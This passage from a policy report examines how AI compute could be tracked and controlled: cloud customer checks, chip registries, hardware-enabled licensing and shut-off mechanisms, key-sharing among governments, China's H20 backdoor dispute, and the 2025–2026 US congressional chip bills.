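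Customer checks are less important in most plans for a pause. Of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the Compute Pause Button and a plan by Miotti and colleagues include them for compute providers. One likely reason is that several of the others would put inspectors inside data centres, where they could examine the work directly. It also matters less who ordered a training run if it is forbidden to everyone.

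### The American rules on renting compute

The Commerce Department made the first attempt at a general American rule in January 2024. Its draft would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that were training a large AI model that could assist malicious cyber activity.

The draft's identity checks came from an order on cyberattacks that President Trump signed in January 2021, and its reports on AI training came from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which has since been revoked. No final rule appears to have followed. In February 2026, Tang and Tran wrote that cloud services still lacked a dedicated system of controls.

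Customer checks have since entered American policy through export controls. The licences for selling H200s to China require the buyer's downstream users to be identified and documented, and forbid unauthorised remote access by third parties. Applicants must also disclose the chips' expected remote users. Tang and Tran doubt that the United States can enforce these conditions inside China, where companies can move chips after import and conceal who benefits from them.

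The November 2026 rule on remote access applies the same approach to data centres elsewhere. Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers, so they will want to know who rents from it, and the operator will have to know who ultimately owns its customers. The rule does not order cloud companies to run a customer-identification scheme.

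According to Morrison Foerster, the duty also continues after the sale and covers later transfers and changes of use, so a data centre that opens with European customers may need a licence if it later takes on large Chinese ones. Companies cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into a foreign product. BIS says it aims to treat remote access more like physical shipments. It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres to be among the main points of dispute.

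The rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a clearer basis for restricting such rentals by extending export-control law to cloud services. As of February 2026, the House of Representatives had passed the bill, but it was still pending in Congress. Tang and Tran's working group considered limits on overseas data centres "quite doable", because the government can attach conditions to the export, but thought that limits on domestic ones raised harder legal questions.

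The November threshold suits a national-lead strategy much better than the other two. It limits how much computing power a Chinese customer can use at once, but not the total over time. A customer just below it would need about five months to reach the European threshold, but could pass MIRI's treaty cap in just over two weeks. The rule wouldn't apply to an American or Indian company renting a hundred times as many chips. Neither gap is a serious flaw if the goal is to keep China behind, because leading American developers use far more computing power than a customer below the threshold can.

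### How much the remote-access controls could matter

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) estimates the effect of these controls on the American lead in compute. It compares the chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. If the United States strictly enforced its rules on renting and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences, the ratio in 2027 would rise from 6 to 12. By 2030 it could be from 5 to 17, depending mainly on how many chips China could make itself.

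Rhodium also models a more permissive policy under which Chinese companies could rent American chips, but only through the large American cloud companies. The ratio would peak at 7 in 2027 and fall to 5 or 3 by 2030. This policy would give up part of the lead in return for knowing what Chinese developers were using. Rhodium considers stopping smuggling and unregulated renting necessary under either policy, so both supporters and opponents of selling to China have a reason to want better records.

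Stricter rules on one route to chips may push buyers to another. Tang and Tran expect tighter control of renting to increase demand for smuggled chips, and easier access to H200s to reduce demand for renting. Customers might also move to cloud providers outside American control. Tang and Tran add that heavy monitoring makes foreign governments more afraid of espionage and encourages them to build their own supply.

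### What one registry could hold

The same database could support several of these policies. IAPS recommended combining pings with a central chip registry, because a chip's location is of little use unless officials know where it is supposed to be. Adding cloud customer records would let a regulator see where chips are and who is using them.

| Record | Pause | Conditional scaling | National lead |
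|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and location of exported chips | Needed | Ownership useful, location less so | Needed |
| Owner and location of domestic chips | Needed | Ownership useful, location less so | Not needed |
| Identity of cloud customers | Useful | Needed near a threshold | Needed for foreign customers |
| Compute used by each customer | Useful | Needed near a threshold | Needed for customers from restricted countries |
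| What the chips are doing | Needed | Needed for large training runs | Seldom needed |

A registry of exported chips and their foreign users would meet most of the needs of a national-lead strategy. The United States could build it under its own laws and without China's consent. The same software could support conditional scaling if the government added domestic customers above a threshold. A few large companies already have most of the extra information in their billing records, although Congress would probably have to authorise its collection.

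A pause could use the chip identities, the landmarks and the inspection methods. Avellar argues that export controls offer a chance to test tools that could later support international agreements, which is a good reason for supporters of a pause to favour them. But the export registry would leave out nearly all of the largest stock of chips, which is in the United States. By Rhodium's figures, the country will have about six times as much compute in 2027 as Chinese companies can use.

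Adding chips in American data centres to the registry would be technically simple, since those sites are easier to reach than foreign ones. It would be harder to let China see and check the entries, and to get the same information in return. Alvarez & Marsal, a consultancy that sells verification services, wants better records so that the United States can use China's dependence on American compute as leverage. If the Chinese government saw that as the registry's purpose, it would have little reason to add its own chips.

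## Rules built into the chip

A registry can show who owns a chip and where it should be, but finding out what the chip is doing still requires an inspector or a cooperative cloud provider. Hardware-enabled mechanisms would move part of that work into the chip or its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. The chip could count its own operations, stop when a permit expired, or produce proof that its owner had kept to a limit.

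Engineers can design such a device without knowing whose limit it will enforce. That depends on who holds a few cryptographic keys.

### Meters, licences and limits on linking

Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, and a regulator could set a maximum for them. But Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and an owner can reach them through the firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a literature review by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, considers them adequate for cooperative companies but not for hostile ones. A tougher design, by James Petrie, would spread thousands of security blocks across the chip. Each block would hold an allowance that falls as the chip works, and would disable an essential circuit when the allowance ran out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

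A meter on each chip does not limit the computation used to train a model, because many chips can train the same model. At 40% of its 16-bit speed, an H100 completes about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, far below any threshold for general-purpose models. Ten thousand H100s complete about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, three times the European threshold. Enforcing a limit therefore requires either combining the meters' counts or keeping the chips in small groups.

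One proposal would let a chip exchange data at full speed only with a small, authorised group of other chips, and would keep its connections to all others below 1 gigabyte per second. This has the same weakness as the slow cables in MIRI's treaty, because developers are learning to train models over slow connections. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet links. Ansari found no analysis of what speed limit would stop the largest training runs without also stopping legitimate scientific computing.

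An operating licence is a short digital message that lets a chip run for a set time. The issuing authority signs it with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key stored inside it. When the licence expires, the chip stops or, in a version described by the research organisation RAND, drops to 1% of its normal performance.

Remote shut-off would work in the same way, with the authority no longer issuing licences. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that a "stop" command would be unreliable because the owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block it. Shorter licences would let the authority shut chips off sooner but make more work for honest operators. With 90-day licences, a smuggled cluster of 10,000 H100s could still finish the 3 × 10^25 FLOP in the example before its licences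 expired.

### Checking rules without revealing the work

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would combine these functions in one device. A sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second, simpler "guarantee processor", and all data going in or out of the AI chip would pass through that processor. To check the size of a training run, the system would work as follows:

1. Each guarantee processor records how many operations its own chip has performed.
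2. When the chip sends a result to another chip, the processor attaches its record.
3. The receiving processor merges that record with its own, keeping a separate figure for every chip that contributed.
4. At the end, the processors add up the figures and issue one signed statement, for example that the model took less than 10^26 FLOP.

The verifier sees only the statement. The weights, the training data and the exact total stay private.

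The separate figures in step 3 prevent double counting. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips kept a single running total, the first would add the returned 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. The separate figures add up to the correct total of 3,000.

A developer might also hide earlier training by saving a half-trained model and loading it again later as "data". Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that an auditor could inspect large inputs or that the device could delay them. They calculate that with a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 FLOP in stages would take at least 30 months. Splitting a large run into small ones defeats simpler caps, but the delay would make this slower.

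The same records could also show that a data centre had not contributed to a forbidden training run. If its declared jobs account for its entire capacity, and none of them fed into such a run, it had no capacity left for one.

If someone broke into the enclosure, it would erase the device's secret keys and could destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep this function separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

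A FlexHEG device could either report to outsiders or enforce rules. A reporting device lets its owner prove a claim to outsiders, who can draw their own conclusions if the owner declines. An enforcing device blocks any work that breaks its rules. It also needs a way to make owners install new rules, so each licence would specify the oldest firmware version allowed to run.

Neither kind can detect what a computation is for. A search for flaws in a program looks the same whether the user means to repair them or exploit them. A developer could also train several models, each within the limit, and combine them into a larger system. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model, and would lower the limit to account for this workaround.

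### How close the mechanisms are

Ansari's April 2026 review rates 20 mechanisms as "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". A near-term mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. One that requires R&D is plausible but has no working prototype, and nobody has a clear plan for building a speculative one. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, so they could miss secret or commercial projects.

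| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Proving what a chip has run, using existing commercial security features | Near-term |
| The same, secure against a hostile state | Requires R&D |
| Limits on linking, built into the chip | Speculative |
| Limits on linking, imposed on the data centre | Near-term |
| Licences enforced by the chip | Requires R&D |
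| Remote shut-off | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Training runs that need several states' signatures | Speculative |

The mechanisms that rival states would need most are the least mature, and security is the largest gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) judges that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, partly because chipmakers seldom let leading outside experts try to break them. Fixing a hardware flaw could require replacing millions of expensive chips. Commercial security features also protected too little of the system. In 2025, Nvidia's could not yet cover a job spread over several GPUs, though the company had said its next generation would.

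A government with its own chip laboratory could probably get through any enclosure. Ansari argues that the enclosure doesn't have to stop such a government, because attacking chips one at a time is too slow to disable the rules on thousands of them. It would be enough for an attack to leave traces that an inspector could find. The greater danger is sabotage during design or manufacturing, which could affect every chip in a production run.

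Time is the other obstacle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for advanced AI for 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. If work began now, chips with flexHEG would replace those without it between about 2030 and 2034. Adding parts to existing chips would be faster but less secure. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), older chips will probably run for years with few guarantees or none.

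### Who signs and who can refuse

A flexHEG device would accept new rules only with enough valid signatures. If it requires *k* signatures from a group of *n* authorities, the number that must refuse in order to block a change is:

refusals needed = n − k + 1

If five governments hold keys and all five must sign, any one of them can block a change. If three must sign, blocking it takes three refusals, and if one signature is enough, all five have to refuse. The same arithmetic applies to licences, where blocking means switching off the chip. The number of signatures required, *k*, therefore matters as much as which governments hold the keys.

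States would also have to agree on the rules, and a rule that applies to everyone can still hurt one country, for example by slowing a type of chip that only its companies use. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect every major state to insist on a veto (*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, 2025). The most risk-tolerant of these states would then limit how strict the rules could be.

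In the basic arrangement, every signatory must approve new rules, and rules expire after a set period, such as three months. If negotiations stall, a smaller number of signatories can extend the old rules, so no single government can shut down the others' data centres by refusing to sign. This works only with at least three signatories, because a majority of two is both of them. If the United States and China were the only signatories and both had to sign an extension, either could shut down every chip in both countries. If one signature were enough, either could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Chips could report which rules they were running, but a government could claim that any chips that failed to report had been lost in transit.

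### One device under three sets of keys

A hypothetical chip needs a new licence every 90 days and blocks any training run above 10^26 FLOP unless it has a signed permit.

Rival states could jointly hold the keys that sign each permit. If the United States and China both had to sign, neither country's laboratories could start a larger run without the other government's consent. A refusal would hold back both countries, so each would gain some assurance that the other had stopped, without seeing its code, which is what supporters of a pause want. This assurance would be temporary, because a country with its own chip factories could go back to making chips without the device, though its rival would have some time to react.

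In the worst case, a country finds a way to free its own chips from the rules and then refuses to sign a repair, so only its rival is still bound. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think rivals would probably do better with devices that only report. With these, a country that caught the other cheating could resume its own work at once, so the cheater would gain less.

Whether a government would still be tempted to cheat depends on how much it values winning the race. Suppose it values winning at 1.5 times the present balance of power, gives defeat and catastrophe a value of zero, and expects a 75% chance of winning if it cheats first. Without a catastrophe, cheating is then worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 times the present balance, so it stops being worthwhile once the risk of catastrophe passes about 11%. Aarne and Petrie's model gives a similar figure of 10%. If the government valued winning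 at three times the present balance, the risk would have to exceed 55% before cheating stopped being worthwhile.

**Keys held by a domestic regulator.** A national agency could sign permits for companies in its own country. It could require an outside audit first and refuse to renew the permit of a company that broke its commitments. The company could fix the problem and apply again, or go to court. The device would then work as an ordinary licence and give conditional scaling a way to enforce a stop, which company policies lack. The device would need less protection against tampering, because the regulator could also send inspectors and impose fines.

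The main danger is abuse, since the agency could also switch off the chips of a company whose politics it disliked. Petrie and colleagues suggest a "baseline" of permitted uses that nobody could revoke, such as small clusters and models already judged safe. But if the baseline contained a mistake, the authorities could not force owners to install a correction.

**Keys held by the exporting state.** Finally, suppose the US Department of Commerce holds the only key and the chip is in a data centre abroad. If the owner moves the chip to a forbidden country, the department withholds the next licence and the chip stops, even if officials never find it. This is very useful to supporters of a national lead, because ordinary export controls become hard to enforce once a chip has left the country.

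The buyer has paid for a chip that a foreign government can turn off, and cannot know whether a shutdown would be meant to punish smuggling or to apply pressure in a trade dispute. When the US government halted sales of the H20 in April 2025, the chips already in China kept running, but it could have turned them off if they had contained this mechanism.

The circuits are identical in all three cases. An update to a flexHEG device can change who signs future updates, so an exporter could later share control with its customers. To do so, the exporter would have to sign an update that reduces its own power. Petrie's small security blocks would not allow this, because their public keys are a permanent part of the chip.

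### China's questions about the H20

China's response to Nvidia's H20 chip gave an early indication of how a buyer might react to a chip that could be shut off from abroad. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington allowed sales to resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible vulnerabilities and "backdoors" (hidden ways around a device's security) in the H20, and to provide supporting documents. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature.

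The notice contained no technical evidence, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or let anyone control them remotely. About eight months later, Ansari's review still found no working prototype of remote shut-off. That makes the regulator's claim doubtful, although a review of published work cannot rule out a secret feature.

The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official paper, also ran a commentary on its WeChat commentary account asking how it could trust Nvidia. Newspapers around the world reported that the paper had published the piece, but China Media Project found that it had appeared only on the messaging app, where the account carries much less authority than the printed page. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* reported that another state-media account had alleged that a hardware back door could shut the chips down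 remotely. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that by 12 August officials had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging use of the H20, especially for government and national security work.

Nvidia gave a fuller answer on 5 August in a post addressed as much to Washington as to Beijing. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that the company's chips have any of these features and argues that they never should. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Its main precedent is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the existence of the back door undermined users' confidence. The post accepts features like remote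 wiping on a phone because they are optional and the owner controls them.

Much of this argument is about secret back doors, but flexHEG's designers want every buyer to know about the mechanism and be able to inspect it. The objection about a single point of failure still applies, because anyone who stole the only signing key could license smuggled chips or approve a malicious update. Requiring several signatures reduces this risk. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in its position, since it wanted to sell to China and avoid new requirements at home.

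The dispute is only moderate evidence that Beijing fears a remote switch, because the Chinese government also wanted companies to buy domestic chips and a security scare served that purpose. Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* traces the later Chinese debate over the H200 and finds that security was one of four objections, along with dependence on American supplies, harm to Chinese chipmakers, and reliance on Nvidia's software. Still, the worry about dependence is partly the same fear that a foreign power could cut off access, and commentators cited the sudden halt in H20 sales as proof that this could happen. The regulator raised the prospect of remote shut-off in response to American officials who had at that point proposed only location checks.

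### Whether open designs and shared keys could restore trust

Supporters of flexHEG would answer such suspicions by publishing the design of the guarantee processor, letting experts from every country examine it, and dividing the keys among several governments. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already publish security chip designs that could serve as a starting point.

Publishing a design does not prove that the factory followed it. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone had sabotaged 1,000 devices, the chance of finding at least one would be 63% (1 − 0.999^1,000). With 5,000 it would be over 99%, and with 100 only about 10%. Sampling would therefore probably expose sabotage on the scale needed for a large secret training run, but would probably miss the few altered devices someone would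 need to steal a model.

Experts can also overlook a weakness that a designer has hidden well. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the National Security Agency planted subtle flaws in two American encryption standards. They propose that rivals design the device together and justify every choice. If the rivals cannot cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless the two processors agreed. This might raise the cost of the protection from about 5% of the chip's price to 10%. It would also give each bloc another way to stop the chip, because a fault in either processor would lock it.

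These measures could convince a buyer that a chip has no hidden off switch, but they do nothing about a switch that everyone knows is there. If the US government holds the only key to that switch, it can turn the chip off even if the chip passes a perfect audit.

Sharing the keys between the exporter and the buyer would protect the buyer from being cut off only if the exporter gave up its power to refuse. Suppose the United States and China each hold a key to the chips that China buys. If both must sign each license, Washington can still cut the chips off alone. If either signature is enough, Beijing can license any chip that reaches it, including smuggled ones.

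Adding a neutral body as a third signatory would allow a compromise in which any two of the United States, China and that body could together issue a licence. The United States could then stop a chip only by persuading the neutral body that the owner had broken the rules, and China could not license a smuggled chip on its own. A buyer might accept those terms. The United States could still punish proven diversion, but it could no longer block a licence for reasons of its own, as it now does when China applies for the best chips.

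Petrie and colleagues expected in April 2025 that export controls and demand for better security would lead to funding for early versions of these mechanisms, and that governments would later adapt them for international agreements. Three months later, the H20 dispute showed the risk that Chinese buyers might spend years learning to avoid chips with the mechanisms before Washington offered to share the keys.

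## Joint support for chip laws in the United States

Since 2025, members of Congress have promoted four bills on advanced chips, with help from groups whose main concern is AI safety. China's internet regulator was probably referring to one of them, the Chip Security Act, when it complained in July 2025 that American lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips. The GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips, failed in December 2025. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put the other three, the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, into the annual defence bill.

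The National Defense Authorization Act has passed every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers try to attach proposals to it that might not pass alone. The House and Senate each approve a version, and negotiators then agree on a single text. They can drop a provision without a separate vote on it.

### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act in 2025, after the government let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 to China. As Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* explains, it was a right of first refusal and not an export ban. Before selling to a "country of concern", a chipmaker would have had to:

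- offer the chips to American customers
- certify that the sale would not create a backlog for those customers or reduce production for them
- show that the foreign buyer was not getting a better price

Countries of concern were those under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, and those hosting an embargoed country's military or intelligence base.

On 9 September 2025, two groups with different politics wrote jointly to the Senate's leaders in support of the bill: Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), which campaigns for AI safety rules, and American Compass, a conservative think tank. They argued that advanced chips were scarce and that chips made for China used the same memory and packaging lines as chips for Americans. They called compute the "jet fuel" that lets start-ups, universities and laboratories train new models. Their letter does not warn about the models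 themselves.

Nvidia replied that there was no shortage, and that selling H20s did not affect its supply of other chips. The letter argued that if chips were plentiful, the law would cost Nvidia almost nothing, because the company could fill every American order and then export the rest. This is a good argument, but it leaves out the delay while an exporter canvasses American buyers and certifies the result. A foreign customer might turn to Huawei in the meantime.

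The two sides also measured scarcity differently. Nvidia counted each chip model separately, and few American companies wanted an H20. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, considered factory capacity and pointed out that a line making H20s could make Blackwell chips instead. Nvidia's distinction was also becoming harder to maintain because, according to MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, the company was developing the B30A, a Blackwell-based chip for China.

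Experts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, came to opposite conclusions about the GAIN AI Act. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* called the bill protectionist because it would ration chips that Chinese companies could otherwise buy legally. Gregory Allen, an adviser at CSIS, told Transformer that demand for Nvidia's chips exceeded supply, so any sale to China would have left fewer chips for other customers.

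David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, urged Senate Republicans to drop the GAIN AI Act. He thought keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips was more important than limiting sales. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) adds that the administration feared the bill would conflict with its recent agreements on chip sales to China.

The Senate passed its defence bill in October 2025 with the GAIN AI Act included, but the House version left the Act out, and negotiators dropped it in December. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a reprinted Bloomberg report, describes a contest between "China hawks and AI safety advocates" on one side and Nvidia and other companies on the other. Senator Jim Banks later put Nvidia's spending against the Act at $5 million, about 0.2% of the $2.4 billion in China sales that Nvidia reported for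 one quarter of 2026. A month after the Act failed, the government eased its licensing policy for the H200.

### The Chip Security Act

Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Eight House members from both parties followed on 15 May with a bill requiring chipmakers to include technology that verifies a chip's location, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

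Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who has designed chips, was one of the sponsors of the Chip Security Act. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that he planned one rule for tracking chips and another to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The Act kept only the tracking rule. Its text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch or a "geofence" that disables a chip outside a permitted area.

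Without those features, the bill could appeal to people who wanted to sell more chips abroad. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the government to explore location verification, even though it would soon oppose the GAIN AI Act. A draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) from the same month begins with the aim of making American technology the foundation of AI worldwide.

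The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that if officials cannot track chips, they must either block sales to countries where smuggling is likely or accept that many chips will end up in China. Tracking would let them approve more sales to honest buyers. But that depends on the government still wanting to keep chips from China. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that this desire "may not exist for much longer".

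The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill from the start. In July 2025 it and several other trade bodies called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review before Congress legislated. The Action Fund objected that the industry wanted the technology proven on a global scale before anyone could require it, and that nobody could prove it on that scale without deploying it.

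The direct cost looks modest. According to Transformer, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that timing the signals might need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The industry could lose more if foreign buyers stop trusting American chips, and China's reaction to the H20 showed that this could happen.

### The March 2026 text and its critics

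The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares its deadlines with those in the original bill:

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
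| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years |
| Adoption of suitable stronger mechanisms | Compulsory | Optional, up to 2 years after the assessment |

If the bill became law in December 2026, exporters might not need any mechanism until December 2027, and stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030. Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines but offers no direct evidence. The suspicion is plausible because the trade bodies had asked for more time.

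If smugglers kept up the rate implied by the estimate of 450,000 chips over 2024 and 2025, they would move about 110,000 chips during the six-month delay. Tracking would not have stopped all of them, but even some of those chips would concern anyone hoping to verify a pause, because 100,000 H100s in one place could perform 10^27 FLOP in about four months.

Rehman, who supports a pause and planned to join a PauseAI march the week of the post, admits to having no legal experience. Rehman's other main complaint is that the bill lists "periodic" audits as one way to comply. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can remove evidence beforehand, so Rehman wants random or very short-notice visits alongside scheduled ones, as in nuclear inspections.

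This weakness is more serious for a treaty than for export controls. An inspector looking for smuggled chips checks whether particular chips are still on site, so an owner who has sold them to a buyer in Shenzhen would have to get the same ones back before the visit. An operator breaking a treaty could simply stop the forbidden training run and delete the files. The word "periodic" allows the Commerce Department to require surprise visits but doesn't oblige it to. Commerce could also choose another method, such as location signals.

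The bill would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants this to be compulsory because the records would help enforce export controls now and might help verify a treaty later. This argument supports both a pause and a national lead more directly than most arguments about the bill, but the record would omit chips that never leave the United States.

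### What Nvidia told Foster

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that when he discussed the technical details privately with Nvidia's representatives, they answered, "yeah, of course we can do this" (interview summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). He said they gave him no written assurance, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

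Foster is a sponsor of the bill and was describing conversations that nobody else has confirmed, but other evidence is consistent with that account. The Action Fund quotes an earlier statement in which Nvidia called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that the company had already built an optional version and demonstrated it privately. Faisal reports that on 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits.

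Nvidia could therefore probably comply with the bill, at least for its newer chips. The association may still have been right about other companies' chips or running such a system worldwide. Its claim that the technique was "untested" was harder to defend, because researchers had already demonstrated it on H100s.

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to prove they have one before connecting. This would revive the part of his plan that the Chip Security Act left out, and it could divide the Act's supporters. The Action Fund has defended tracking partly by promising that nobody wants a kill switch. A proposal for operating licences so soon afterwards would support the Chinese regulator's suspicion that tracking was only a first step.

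### The 2027 defence bill

The AI OVERWATCH Act, Banks's successor to the GAIN AI Act, is much closer to a ban. It would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres. The Commerce Department began to limit such use through its own rule in November 2026.

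The department already refuses most licences for Blackwell chips, so the ban would mainly stop a president from changing that policy, as one did for the H20 and the H200. Sales of the H200 could continue case by case unless Congress objected.

The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. An earlier version would have banned servicing of restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened the ban so that companies could apply for American permission. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

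Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill in July 2026 (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The other two were expected to follow. The Chinese embassy objected that such measures would cause "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

A scandal at Nvidia then gave the bills more momentum. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November after reports that he had had an affair with an alleged Chinese agent. The board reinstated him later that month, saying his return posed no national security risk. Lawmakers from both parties attacked the decision, and several said it made tighter controls more urgent, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang faces Senate hearing as both parties attack his return*. The scandal may have sped up the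 bills, but it did not prompt them, since they were already part of the Senate negotiations in July.

On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Negotiators had not published the final text by 4 December. Both chambers still had to vote on it, and President Trump would have to sign it.

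Scott's committee questioned Huang the same day. In 2025 Huang had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, but he now acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Banks said that Nvidia had spent millions fighting his earlier bill and that Huang was now claiming to support it.

### Who took which side, and why

The table gives the reasons each side offered in public, except for Microsoft and Amazon, whose interest comes from the Bloomberg report.

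| Person or group | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and Cotton, Republican senators | For the GAIN AI Act; each wrote one of the later bills | Beat China in AI and keep advanced chips from its government |
| Elizabeth Warren, Democratic senator | For all four bills | American firms should not queue behind Chinese technology giants; exported chips should be traceable |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation and American Compass | For the GAIN AI Act | Chips are scarce, and American developers need them |
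| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | For the Chip Security Act | Stop smuggling, protect the American lead and allow more exports to allies |
| Rehman, a supporter of a pause | For a faster, stricter Chip Security Act | Stop smuggling and keep records that could help verify a treaty |
| Microsoft and Amazon | For the GAIN AI Act | Get chips ahead of Chinese rivals |
| Anthropic and other leading AI developers | No formal statement on the GAIN AI Act by autumn 2025 | None given |
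| Nvidia | Against the GAIN AI Act; did not endorse the Chip Security Act in 2025 | No shortage exists; restrictions would hurt competition and customers' trust |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | Against the GAIN AI and Chip Security Acts | Tracking is costly, untested and perhaps infeasible |
| David Sacks | Against the GAIN AI Act | Chinese companies should stay dependent on American chips |

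Sacks could oppose a limit on legal chip sales and still want to stop illegal ones. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes him as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable.

The AI developers' silence is harder to interpret, especially Anthropic's, because Amodei already supported export controls in general. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that developers were afraid to speak because Nvidia could "move you to the back of the line." MacKenzie was campaigning against Nvidia at the time, but his explanation may be true of smaller companies. Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill even though they buy many of Nvidia's chips, but they have far more bargaining power than a start-up.

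Companies that sell verification services, such as Alvarez & Marsal, have a commercial reason to want chip tracking. The reason Alvarez & Marsal gives is leverage over China, which is another national-lead argument.

### The "doomer" label

In its 2025 lobbying, Nvidia portrayed rules written by Republicans as left-wing paranoia spread by "doomers", a mocking name for people who think AI could destroy humanity. The company applied the term loosely. In response to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* (2025), which covered the GAIN AI Act, a spokesperson called the Biden administration's abandoned diffusion rule "doomer science fiction" and accused unnamed pundits of feeding Congress false news about chip supply.

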